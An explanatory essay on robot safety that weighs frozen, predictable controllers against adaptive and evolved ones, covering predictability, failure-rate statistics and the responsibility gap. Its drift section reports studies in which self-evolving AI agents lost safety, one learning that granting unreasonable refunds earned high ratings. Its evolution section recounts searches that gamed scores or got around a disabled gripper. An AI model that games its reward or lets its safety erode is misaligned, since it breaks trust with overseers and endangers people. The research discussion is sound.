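# Fixed, predictable design as a safety principle for autonomous robots, and the case for evolved and adaptive controllers

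## What does it mean for a robot to behave as designed and not change itself?

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person steering each movement. Its controller, which is usually software, turns sensor readings into actions. When the front edge of a robot vacuum cleaner bumps into something, the controller makes the robot reverse and turn. A humanoid's controller uses camera images and joint angles to compute commands for dozens of motors. Engineers can write a controller by hand, train one from data, or have a computer search for one.

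Robots of this kind are moving out of structured industrial settings and into places where untrained people stand next to them. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) report that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have operated in private homes, and name Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X among the companies developing robots for human surroundings.

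On one view of robot safety, a robot should do what its makers designed and tested it to do, and should not alter its own control system in ways they cannot foresee. Research on learning and artificial evolution instead favours robots that can adapt. Alan Turing suggested in the 1950s that intelligent machines capable of adaptation would be too difficult for a person to conceive, and that mutation and selection could produce them instead. Roboticists ran the first experiments on evolving the behaviour of autonomous robots in the early 1990s, according to *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010).

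### The principle in two parts

Under this principle, a robot's behaviour must stay within what its designers specified, and its controller must not change while the robot is in use, except through an update that people have reviewed.

Designers cannot list every movement a robot may make, so they specify limits instead. A safety property states precisely something the robot must never do. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2011) starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which says a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. She finds it too general to implement directly. Engineers need a property they can test on a system, and her example of such a property, for a software agent, is "Never delete a user's file."

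Pagliarani and colleagues define a safety margin for robots that touch people, ρ = 1 − F/F_max, where F is the contact force and F_max is the largest force allowable in that context. If the limit were 100 newtons, a push of 60 would give a margin of 0.4, and a push of 120 would give −0.2, which is a violation. The limit depends on whom the robot touches. For contact near a premature infant's head, it must be based on evidence about that infant's vulnerability, not on figures for adult factory workers. Whether a robot behaves as designed therefore always depends on the users, tasks and places it was designed for.

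A robot can act differently from one day to the next without any change to its controller. Floreano and Keller describe small wheeled robots that roamed an arena and returned to a charging spot only when their simulated batteries had fallen to about 10 per cent. The robots changed their behaviour in response to the battery reading, while the connection strengths in their neural networks stayed fixed throughout each run. A controller is frozen if its program and learned parameters do not change in use, even if the robot's behaviour varies.

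*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) uses three tests to identify real change. The update must come from the robot's own experience or from human feedback, it must last, and the robot must be able to start the process itself. Ordinary retraining by the manufacturer fails the third test, and the fixed-design principle allows it once someone has reviewed the result.

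A robot can meet one of these demands without meeting the other. A robot with a frozen controller may do something that nobody specified when it meets a scene unlike any in its training. Gordon's agents change their own plans in the field, but their behaviour stays within its limits because a program checks after each change whether the stated properties still hold. The usual reason for freezing the controller anyway is that a test carried out before release is evidence about the robot in someone's kitchen only if that robot is still, in the relevant respects, the one the maker tested.

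### Four senses of "predictable"

Advocates of fixed design say it makes robots predictable. Predictability can mean at least four things, and a robot can have some of them without the others.

A robot is *repeatable* if the same input always produces the same action. Any controller that computes its output by a fixed formula with no random element is repeatable, including most neural networks once training has stopped. Repeatability makes faults much easier to find. It helps bystanders less, because noisy sensors rarely deliver exactly the same input twice, and a small difference in input can produce a large difference in action.

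A robot is *bounded* if its behaviour stays within a stated range, even if that behaviour isn't repeatable. In Gordon's example of two planetary rovers and a lander, when the far rover is collecting samples, its plan allows it either to collect more or to deliver what it has. The check covers every sequence of actions the plan permits. If all of them satisfy the property being checked, the rover is bounded, even though nobody can say which sequence will occur. Repeatability doesn't make a robot bounded, because the robot could repeat the same dangerous swing of the arm every time.

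A robot is *anticipatable* if people nearby can tell what it is about to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) divides this quality in two. It uses "predictable" for motion that matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and "legible" for motion from which an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out. The paper's experiments supported the claim that the two can conflict. In an example from *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), a robot arm reaches for one of two objects that stand side by side. A straight reach is efficient and expected, but for most of its length it could be heading for either object. A path that curves out early is less efficient but reveals the target sooner.

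Pagliarani and colleagues turn the observer's expectation into a score:

M = (1/N) log p_H(ξ | g, s)

Here ξ is the path the robot took, cut into N steps, g is its goal, s is the situation, and p_H is a model of how likely people would have thought that path. Higher scores mean closer agreement with expectation. If observers would have given each step of a hundred-step reach a probability of one half, the score is about −0.69. If one of those steps is replaced by a lunge to which they would have given one chance in a thousand, the score drops only to about −0.76. The lunge barely changes the average, even though it is the one event the person at the table will remember, so Pagliarani and colleagues want evaluators to report rare and extreme behaviour as well.

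Finally, a robot is *stable over time* if it behaves next month as it did when it was tested. Designers freeze the controller to achieve this.

A frozen neural network doesn't change over time, but its behaviour can still be impossible to anticipate. A hypothetical kitchen robot hands people cups using a network that its maker trained, tested in October and then froze. In November the network's parameters are the same, and it responds to any given camera image as it did before. Then a sleeve briefly blocks the camera halfway through a handover, the network's output jumps, and the arm swings away to the counter. The robot would have done the same in October if anyone had tested it with a sleeve, but the person reaching for the cup had no way to see the movement coming. To reduce such abrupt changes of behaviour, Pagliarani and colleagues recommend testing learned motion policies with failed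 observations and ambiguous human movements.

A robot that changes its behavior can also become easier to predict. Pagliarani and colleagues propose using people's demonstrations, and the corrections they make while the robot is moving, to estimate what they expect. A robot that kept adjusting its motion to such corrections would behave differently a month later, but the people who live with it might find it easier to anticipate.

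Requiring a robot to behave as designed keeps its behaviour bounded, and requiring it not to change itself keeps that behaviour stable. Neither requirement lets people anticipate what the robot will do unless designers work on that separately. None of the four qualities guarantees safety by itself, because a robot can follow exactly the path everyone expected and still hit someone too hard.

### The fast loop and the slow loop

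Nguyen and colleagues describe a robot in use with two equations, and these make it easier to say exactly what a frozen robot lacks. The fast loop runs whenever the robot is acting:

a_t = π_τ(x_t)

The letter t counts control steps. At step t, the controller receives the input x_t, which includes the current sensor readings, and produces the action a_t, such as a set of motor commands. The policy π is the rule that maps inputs to actions, and its subscript τ identifies the version in use. Each version stays in use for many steps, so version 7 produces every action until version 8 replaces it. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the fast loop runs on a timescale of milliseconds to seconds.

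The slow loop replaces one version with the next:

s_{τ+1} = E(s_τ, e_τ, θ_τ)

The state s_τ holds everything about the robot that an update might alter: its policy, its perception software, its memory (including stored skills), its way of breaking tasks into steps, and the description of its own body, such as sensor calibration, on which the software relies. The experience the robot has gathered is e_τ. The procedure E turns the old state and experience into a new state, and its settings, θ_τ, might include how large a change it may make at once. Nguyen and colleagues call E the "evolution operator", which is slightly misleading because E can be any method of learning and need not involve an evolutionary algorithm. They also let the settings θ change with experience, through a further and slower update, so the robot can change how it learns.

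For a frozen robot, s_{τ+1} = s_τ, so accumulated experience changes nothing. Nguyen and colleagues report that most humanoid systems are trained beforehand and then left unchanged, and that their performance can degrade as their surroundings, users and bodies drift away from the training conditions. A reviewed update also fits the equation. In that case the maker's engineers carry out the slow loop by collecting records from robots in the field, retraining the controller, testing it and sending out the new version. The principle therefore permits the slow loop, provided that a person reviews each change.

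How practical that is depends on how fast the robot changes, because no maker reviews a software release within minutes. Nguyen and colleagues put the slow loop at hours to months, but some of the systems in their survey change faster. DayDreamer, a learning method that runs directly on physical robots, taught a four-legged robot to roll over, stand and walk in about one hour, without a simulator or manual resets. When the experimenters then began to push the robot, it adapted within ten minutes. TTT-Parkour, a system for humanoids, scans unfamiliar terrain, rebuilds it in simulation and retrains the policy there, also in under ten minutes.

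A reviewed update requires someone to examine the finished controller as a whole, so supervising a robot while it learns is not enough either. In HIL-SERL, another method in the survey, a human operator corrects robot arms as they learn, and the corrections are used in training. The arms reached 100 per cent success across a range of dexterous tasks within one to two and a half hours, by which time the operator no longer needed to step in. The operator had approved or rejected particular movements, but nobody had examined the controller that resulted.

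### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm varies candidate designs at random, keeps those that score best on a fitness function, and repeats. Floreano and Keller describe the usual setup for robots, in which each candidate is a genome, a string of characters that encodes, for example, the connection strengths in a small neural network. The first genomes are random, and so is the robots' behaviour. The experimenters measure how well each candidate does the task, select the best genomes, pair them to mix their contents, add random mutations, and test the new generation.

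A very small case shows the mechanism. Take a robot with two light sensors at the front and a wheel on each side, which is to drive to a lamp. The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg made imaginary vehicles of this sort well known in 1984, and *Braitenberg Vehicles as Developmental Neurosimulation* (2020) applies a genetic algorithm, a common type of evolutionary algorithm, to the connections between such a vehicle's sensors and its motors. Here the whole controller is two numbers, p and q:

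left wheel speed = p × left light + q × right light

right wheel speed = p × right light + q × left light

The number p links each sensor to the wheel on its own side, and q links it to the opposite wheel. The search starts from p = 0.5 and q = 0.5. With those values both wheels turn at the same speed, so the robot drives straight wherever the lamp is. The algorithm makes four copies of this pair and adds a small random amount to each number in each copy. It tests every copy with the lamp ahead and to the left, where the left sensor at first reads 0.8 and the right 0.4. The fitness function is 100 minus the robot's final distance from the lamp in centimetres. The figures are made up, though the wheel speeds follow from the formulas.

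| Variant | p | q | Left wheel at start | Right wheel at start | First turn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.56 | right, away from the lamp | 25 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.72 | left, towards the lamp | 85 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.68 | slightly left | 60 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.68 | right, away from the lamp | 20 |

The algorithm keeps B and discards the rest. In the next generation it makes four mutated copies of B, scores them, and repeats the process. The rule that each sensor should drive the opposite wheel harder emerged without anyone writing it, because copies that happened to have it ended up nearer the lamp. The score measures only distance, so a variant that runs over a cat on the way does as well as one that avoids it. Such gaps are one reason evolved controllers surprise their makers.

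Real experiments use the same steps on a larger scale. Floreano and Keller describe an experiment with a two-wheeled robot that had eight distance sensors and a network connecting every sensor to both wheels. The experimenters ran three separate populations of 80 candidates each, and within 100 generations most of the robots were driving round a looping maze without collisions.

In similar work at Sony, Hornby, Takamura and colleagues (2005) evolved gaits for the company's robot dogs on the physical robots, as described in *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits with Two Quadruped Robots*. Each gait was a list of numbers that set properties such as body posture, step length and the timing of each leg, and the population held thirty lists. To test a gait, the robot ran towards a strip of coloured cloth for up to seven seconds and measured its speed and straightness with its own sensors. The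 score was the product of the two measurements, averaged over three trials, with a fall scoring zero for that trial. A mutation changed between one and eight of the numbers, each by no more than 5 per cent of its initial search range. Hornby and colleagues say that the evolved gaits were better than the ones people had developed by hand, and the first consumer version of the AIBO robot dog used an evolved gait.

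An "evolved" controller may be fixed or still changing, since the term refers only to how the controller was produced. Sony's team found the AIBO gait through an evolutionary search before the robot was sold. In Gordon's scheme, evolution in simulation can produce the plan before release, and evolutionary operators then keep changing it in the field.

### What changes, when, and who approves it

An adaptive controller falls between a frozen controller and a learning one. It adjusts some of its own settings during operation by a rule fixed in advance. For example, a warehouse robot might brake earlier when its load is heavier. Authors define "adaptive" differently. In *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026) call a system adaptive when it adjusts its behaviour within a given design, even if its model parameters change, and self-evolving when it alters the design itself: its memory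 organisation, tasks, model architecture or body. They say no complete self-evolving robot exists yet by that standard. But their definition of "adaptive" is too broad for safety purposes, because a lasting change to the parameters alone can make a robot act in ways that nobody tested.

A more useful test is to take two identical robots, use them differently for a month, and then put them in the same situation with the same load. Two warehouse robots with the braking rule will brake at the same point once their settings have adjusted to the load, but two robots that learn in use may not. The maker cannot predict how much the learning robots will differ, because it tested neither in its present form. The maker of the braking robot can examine the rule and the full range of settings it allows before release, so it can fairly claim to have approved every adjustment in advance. Whether that claim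 holds depends on how narrow the range is and how thoroughly the maker tested it.

| Case | What changes | When | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written and frozen | The program, when engineers rewrite it | Before release, then only at a reviewed update | The maker, who can read the program as well as test it |
| Learned and frozen (most present humanoids) | The parameters of a neural network, during training | Before release, then only at a reviewed update | The maker, mainly on the strength of tests |
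| Evolved and frozen (the AIBO gait) | The parameters or structure of the controller, from one generation to the next | Before release, in simulation or on a test robot | The maker, who chooses which result to install |
| Adaptive within a fixed rule (the braking robot) | A few named settings, within limits | Continually during operation | The maker approves the rule and its limits once; nobody approves each adjustment |
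| Learning or evolving in use (DayDreamer, Gordon's agents) | Parameters, plans, stored skills or the robot's model of its body, with lasting effect | After release, over minutes to months | Nobody, or an automatic check, unless the design makes each change wait for a person |

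## Why would a robot that changes itself be less safe?

Few writers explicitly state fixed design as a rule. The roboticists Murphy and Woods come close in their proposed replacement for Asimov's First Law, which appears in Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017). Under their law, nobody may deploy a robot unless the people and the machine together meet "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics." This puts a duty on people at the moment of deployment, but it doesn't settle what happens if the robot met the standard then and has since altered its controller.

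The philosopher Andreas Matthias doesn't endorse the principle of fixed, predictable design, but he explains its appeal clearly in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He describes an operating manual as a way of handing over control of a device to its buyer. The manual specifies "the precise set of actions and reactions" to expect in normal use, so the buyer can predict what the device will do and decide how to use it. Once a robot has rewritten its own controller, the manual is no longer accurate, and the buyer can't rely on it to predict what the robot will do.

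The arguments against self-modification concern evidence, responsibility and drift, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### Tests support only the version tested

A robot that runs for n hours without a dangerous failure could still have a true failure rate well above zero. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. If the rate were above 3/n, the chance of at least one failure in that time would have been more than 95 per cent. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate, and call this the rule of three.

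A robot that runs day and night and changes its controller once a week runs each version for 168 hours. A week without failures gives an upper bound of 3/168, or about 0.018 dangerous failures per hour, which is compatible with one every 56 hours. The next week's version is new, so its failure-free hours have to be counted from zero. However many years the robot works, its running hours alone never give its owner a better bound for the current version.

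A thousand identical robots with frozen controllers run for a total of 168,000 hours in the same week. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.000018 per hour, or one failure in 56,000 hours. The maker can add their hours together because every hour tests the same controller.

If each of the thousand robots has learned from its own household, the maker can't simply pool their hours. Suppose 990 have learned nothing harmful, but ten have picked up a habit that causes a dangerous failure every 1,000 hours on average. Those ten run for a combined 1,680 hours a week, so there is about a 19 per cent chance that the whole fleet gets through the week without a failure. If it does, the maker would report a bound of 0.000018 failures per hour. That bound would be correct for the fleet's average, which is 0.00001, but ten households would have a robot 56 times as dangerous as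 the bound.

For rare and serious harms, a robot needs a very large number of test hours even if it never learns. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles to give 95 per cent confidence that they kill fewer people than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. (The rule of three gives 300 million for that rate.) Waymo, the robotaxi company, claimed 20 million miles at the time. Even if a single unchanged version had driven all of them without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would have been 15 per 100 million miles. No company could complete the required miles if it changed the software every week and had to restart the count each time.

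One reply is that safety claims never rest on running hours alone. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) recounts that civil aviation engineers in the 1990s couldn't afford to run tests long enough to demonstrate the very low failure rates required, so part of the confidence had to come from other sources. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests one such source. Engineers can build a subsystem with a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, without machine learning and verify it by conventional methods. If that subsystem doesn't change while the rest of the robot learns, the evidence about it remains valid, provided that the learning can't bypass it or put the robot in situations where stopping doesn't help.

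Another reply is that evidence about the old version can count towards the new one if the change is small or an improvement. Statisticians can handle such cases with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a few beliefs that he or she can justify, then uses the least favourable result from all the probability distributions that fit them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes work that uses this method to support claims about a new system when evidence suggests that it improves on the one it replaces.

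This works better for one change than for many. Suppose that testing has made a maker 95 per cent sure that the first version's failure rate is acceptable, and that each week its engineers are 99 per cent sure that the latest change made nothing worse. After one change, the maker can still claim at least 94 per cent confidence. After a year of weekly changes, it can guarantee only 43 per cent, because in the worst case the 1 per cent doubts from all 52 changes add up. Safe operation restores some confidence, but each version runs for only 168 hours before the next change.

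Showing that a change is small is also harder than it looks. Suppose the maker can prove that last week's learning altered only how the robot goes through one type of doorway, which takes up 1 per cent of its time. The old evidence still covers the other 99 per cent. For failures in those doorways, however, the maker has only one week's experience, and the bound is still 0.018 per hour of operation, because the robot might now fail very often there. For safety purposes, a change is small only if someone can limit the harm the altered behaviour could do. The same applies to an adaptive controller whose rule can reach settings that nobody tested. The X-15 rocket plane that crashed in 1967 had an adaptive flight controller.

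Incomplete failure records can also lower confidence in a robot's safety. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers assessors who know that two failures occurred but not which type each one was. To be conservative, they should calculate their confidence for every possible split between the types and use the lowest figure. A maker whose logs don't show which version was running when a robot failed would presumably have to do something similar.

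The evidence argument also applies to frozen robots, up to a point. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) covers both a new system in a familiar environment and a familiar system in a new environment. In both cases, the assessor has to ask how much of the earlier evidence still applies. If a frozen robot was tested in single-storey flats, some of that evidence no longer applies when the robot is used in a house with stairs.

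So this is a stronger argument against frequent changes that differ from one robot to the next than against change in general. If a maker sends the same reviewed update to all thousand robots, the fleet's bound returns to 0.000018 after a week without failures.

### Who answers for what the robot has learned?

Matthias starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary products, this makes it clear who is responsible. If someone uses a candle normally and the house burns down, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles are not supposed to explode.

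A machine that learns in use upsets this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to choose its route. It then falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused the fall. The programmer can reply that the learning method was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover acted on facts it had gathered on Mars. In another case, an advanced version of Sony's AIBO robot dog keeps adjusting its walk at home. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, and while galloping it runs into a small child and injures him. The parents only switched the robot on, and nobody at Sony programmed it to gallop.

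Matthias describes how programmers have gradually lost control over their machines as programming methods have changed. Programmers can inspect and correct every line of a program they write themselves, but they can only test a trained neural network's behaviour from outside. If the network goes on learning in use, even those tests are incomplete, because what it has stored keeps changing. Learning by trial and error also requires errors, so the designer has to permit some. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to bear responsibility for what it does, a problem he calls the "responsibility gap".

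Someone could take that as a reason to ban machines that learn while in use. Matthias argued in 2004 that giving up such machines is unrealistic, because planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for simple fixed programs. That argument is weaker now, because a maker can train a neural network on a task that nobody could program by hand, then freeze it before sale.

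The main objection to Matthias concerns the designer. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, ask whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. They picture the agent's controller as a table and compare tables that the agent can't modify with tables that it can. To a user, an agent with an unmodifiable table may seem to act on its own, but the designer can see the table and bears full responsibility for what the agent does. If the table is fully modifiable and the agent can learn, they hold that the designer still "retains strong moral responsibility". The change from "full" to "strong" allows for some difference between the cases, but not for a gap in responsibility.

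The Technology and Society article argues against Matthias that any responsibility gap would result from people's decisions to deploy machines without knowing how they will behave, not from the complexity of the technology. Designers of a learning machine can't predict each action, but they can ask whether it is reliable enough for its task, and somebody decides that it is. The article also spreads responsibility more widely than Matthias does. For a robot that finds its own way around a hospital, the engineers are responsible for adequate testing, the hospital for training its staff and checking that the robot fits its procedures, and the operators for using it as intended.

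Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote about lifts that learn traffic patterns. If such a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, he says, the manufacturer can't justly be held responsible for that particular delay, but it might be responsible for selling lifts of this type without proper warning. The same reasoning applies to the galloping dog. Sony could not have foreseen the gallop, but it would have known that the gait would change and that small children sit on living-room floors, and it could have capped the dog's speed.

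Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, point out that Tesla's customers agreed to use a driving system that was still improving on real roads, but the pedestrians who shared the risk did not. They ask who should answer for a catastrophic error that no programmer introduced or could have specifically predicted, and that nobody could have prevented except by keeping the machine from acting and learning in society, which is a choice open to its maker. They say that responsible creators would ideally release a self-learning system only when its failure rate in controlled settings is markedly lower than that of the average person doing the same task. They add that holding such systems back also carries serious risks where human error kills many people, as in driving and medicine.

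These replies defeat the gap argument's claim that nobody is responsible, but a narrower claim survives. When a robot learns in use, its maker can be blamed less for a particular act and more for releasing a robot that could learn to act that way, and that charge may be harder to prove. Freezing the controller helps because, after an accident, engineers can examine the same controller they approved. But it doesn't restore the control Matthias had in mind, since he says a neural network is opaque even after its training has ended. A maker could also address much of the narrower claim without freezing the controller, by limiting what the robot can learn and keeping a copy of every version.

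Matthias later looked for ways to close the gap. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) proposed five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility that could apply to such machines. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which is closer to his critics' position.

### Drift in agents that change themselves

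According to the argument from drift, repeated self-modification tends to make a robot less safe, even if nobody attacks it and every task it learns from is harmless. This is a stronger claim than the evidence argument, which is only that we don't know whether a changed robot is safe.

The main experimental support comes from software. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe *Your Agent May Misevolve* as the first systematic study of the problem, which they call "misevolution". They tested agents built on large language models, AI systems trained on text that can also write code and operate other programs. The agents could change by retraining the model, adding to a memory of past tasks, making or collecting software tools, or rearranging their workflow, the sequence of steps they follow. Shao and colleagues measured safety before and after changes to the model, the memory and the workflow.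 They also tried some simple repairs.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, trained on coding tasks it set itself (Absolute-Zero, 7B base) | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Model, trained on computer tasks chosen from its own failures (SEAgent) | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% | not reported |
| Memory, after three rounds of fixing software (SE-Agent) | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
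| Workflow, after 20 rounds of optimisation (AFlow) | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of the repairs in the table brought safety back to its starting level. The repair for the memory agent was an instruction to treat past experience as reference material and not as rules. The repair for the workflow was an instruction to pay attention to safety when combining answers. The optimised workflow generated three solutions and picked the best, which is not an obviously unsafe design. But the selection step favoured detailed solutions, and when the request was for malicious code, the most detailed solution was often the most harmful.

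The tests on tools had no earlier measurement for comparison, so they show vulnerability more than drift. In 25 cases, an agent received a harmless task for which it might write a tool, then a similar task in which careless use of that tool would be dangerous. Across eight models, an average of 65.5 per cent of the runs were unsafe. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools, the best-performing model refused only 7.28 per cent of the time.

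The speed of the drift varied. Shao and colleagues checked the Absolute-Zero models every ten steps over 200 steps of self-training and found that safety declined gradually. In a simulated customer-service job that ran for 100 rounds, an agent with a growing memory stayed safe until about round 60, then abruptly became less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and afterwards it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

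Gradual decline is hard to catch if each version is compared only with the one before. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a 1 per cent loss in safety compliance per generation, too small to trigger an alarm, adds up to about 40 per cent after 50 generations. This figure is calculated, not measured, and assumes that every loss goes in the same direction. The survey gives a reason why they might: "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away." A maker can guard against gradual decline by comparing each version with the original.

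*SEABench* (2026), a later test suite for self-changing agents, criticises Shao and colleagues for comparing overall scores without showing that particular failures resulted from self-evolution rather than chance or another factor. A study closer to robotics partly answers that criticism. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents household tasks that a domestic robot might do, and let them store what they learned from harmless tasks only. The models themselves did not change. The agents then received harmful household instructions, and all seven models carried out more of them with the stored experience than without it. GPT-4o's rate rose from 21.2 to 29.0 per cent, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 30.1 to 39.0.

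Zhao and colleagues then checked whether longer prompts alone could explain the rise by replacing the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 27.9 per cent of the harmful household instructions with the experience and 23.4 per cent with the padding. DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out 32.3 per cent with the experience and stayed at its original 24.5 per cent with the padding. The content of the memories evidently mattered. They recorded how to get things done and made the agents readier to act, but an action that is useful in cooking, such as lighting a flame, can be dangerous in other circumstances. Memories of refusing harmful tasks reduced the problem, but they also led agents to refuse harmless requests.

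The mechanism behind this carries over to robots. A learning process that rewards finished tasks will tend to erode any caution that slows the robot down, unless the score also counts caution. Learning will tend to make falls rarer, because a robot that falls over usually fails at its task. But a robot that brushes past an elderly person a little too fast may finish sooner with no loss to its score. Drift is therefore most likely to cause harms that the score doesn't count. The memory result also applies fairly directly to any robot that plans with a language model and keeps a record of past jobs, and it shows that freezing the model's parameters isn't enough to keep the robot's behavior fixed.

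The numbers for software agents don't carry over to robots. Most of them measure whether an agent refuses a malicious request, but a robot can injure someone while following an innocent one. None measures force, speed or distance from a person. A robot can also have protections that software agents lack, such as motors too weak to break a bone. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can go back to a safe one, but a robot may already have injured someone by then.

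Direct evidence from robots is scarce. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that almost all known losses of safety come from text and code. The one exception is SEAgent, which works from images of a computer screen. The survey leaves open whether a self-changing system can preserve a safety property from cycle to cycle without human input. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), which surveys embodied systems, draws on the same four software pathways when it discusses self-evolution. Nguyen and colleagues found no existing humanoid system that explicitly prevents an update from removing a safety-critical ability, and they report that current safeguards largely overlook changes to the robot's model of its own body. They propose measuring a "safety-regression rate" over a robot's working life, but there is no standard benchmark yet for self-evolving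 humanoids. Drift has therefore been demonstrated in software and is plausible in robots, but its size in robots is unknown.

### A controller can be fixed and still unsafe

This evidence compares a robot that changes with the same robot left unchanged, so it doesn't show that the original robot was safe. Before any self-training, SEAgent already completed 39.5 per cent of the unsafe tasks in its test, and AFlow's original one-step workflow produced malicious code in 54.4 per cent of cases. Freezing either agent at the start would have prevented the drift but left the agent dangerous.

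Freezing the controller also gives every robot in a fleet the same faults. Sharing a controller lets the thousand identical robots gather evidence quickly, but it also means that if the controller misreads a glass door in low winter sun, all thousand may make that mistake in the same week. *Certified Control* mentions Tesla owners who showed on social media that their own cars tended to repeat mistakes that had led to fatal accidents. A human driver who survived such a mistake would probably have learned from it.

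A defender of fixed design can answer that a fault in an unchanging controller at least stays the same. Engineers can reproduce it, correct it and send the correction to every robot, whereas in a fleet whose robots have learned separately, a repair that works on one may not work on the next. This advantage is real, but it lasts only while the maker keeps looking for faults and issuing updates. If the maker goes out of business, a robot with an unchanging controller will repeat its mistake for as long as it is used.

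## Why are evolved controllers hard to predict, and does freezing them help?

A frozen controller keeps the faults it already had. An evolved controller may have faults that no engineer would have thought of, because no engineer decided how it should work. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) call this second-order engineering. People build a system that builds the robot, so they have less influence over the robot itself.

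The search for a lamp-seeking robot could have kept a variant that ran over a cat, because survival depended only on the fitness score. A search will also keep a mutation that raises the score because of an error in the simulator's physics or an oddity of one motor. Eiben and colleagues call such selection "blind". They imagine robots that dismantle houses for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber because this helps with the task they evolved to do.

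Testing large numbers of candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose one random design in a thousand would trigger a simulator flaw that adds a large bonus to its score. An engineer who tries 20 designs by hand has about a 2 per cent chance of triggering the flaw. A search that tries 10,000 designs should trigger it about ten times, and the algorithm copies those ten designs because they score best. Within a few generations, most of the population may depend on the flaw. The winner's score is therefore likely to overstate how well it would do the real job.

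### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

For years researchers shared stories of such surprises by word of mouth. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 of them from the work of more than 50 researchers.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, along with the small neural networks that drove their joints. He wanted the creatures to move over land, so he scored their average speed along the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Falling turned a tall body's potential energy into speed, and some of the creatures somersaulted to keep going for longer. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he began to score it.

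Peter Krcah, who built on this work, tried to evolve creatures that jumped. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that scored well without moving. To rule out the towers, Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures then scored nearly ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long, thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up into the air, so it scored well by falling rather than jumping.

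Sims and Krcah had chosen scores that didn't match what they wanted. In work on soft robots by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the problem was in the simulator. To save computing time, it used larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The search produced creatures with only a few cells, and the steps became so large that the lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the floor in a way no real robot could.

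An evolutionary search can also get around a deliberate restriction. Ecarlat and colleagues used one to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close on command, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. The search found a fast sweep that struck the box at the right angle to force the fingers apart, so that the gripper held it firmly. Disabling part of a robot for safety may therefore not prevent the behaviour that part made possible.

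Some unexpected solutions work better than the expected ones. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for real robots built like the lamp-seeking one, to see whether evolution would find Braitenberg's solution, in which each sensor drives the opposite wheel. Some of their robots backed into the light, and others reached it by spinning in lopsided circles. Far more combinations of connection strengths produce spinning than produce Braitenberg's steering, which needs a delicate balance, so a random search is much more likely to find spinning. The spinning robots coped better with differences between individual robots, still worked at high motor speeds and got stuck in corners less often, but a person standing nearby would probably have found them harder to predict.

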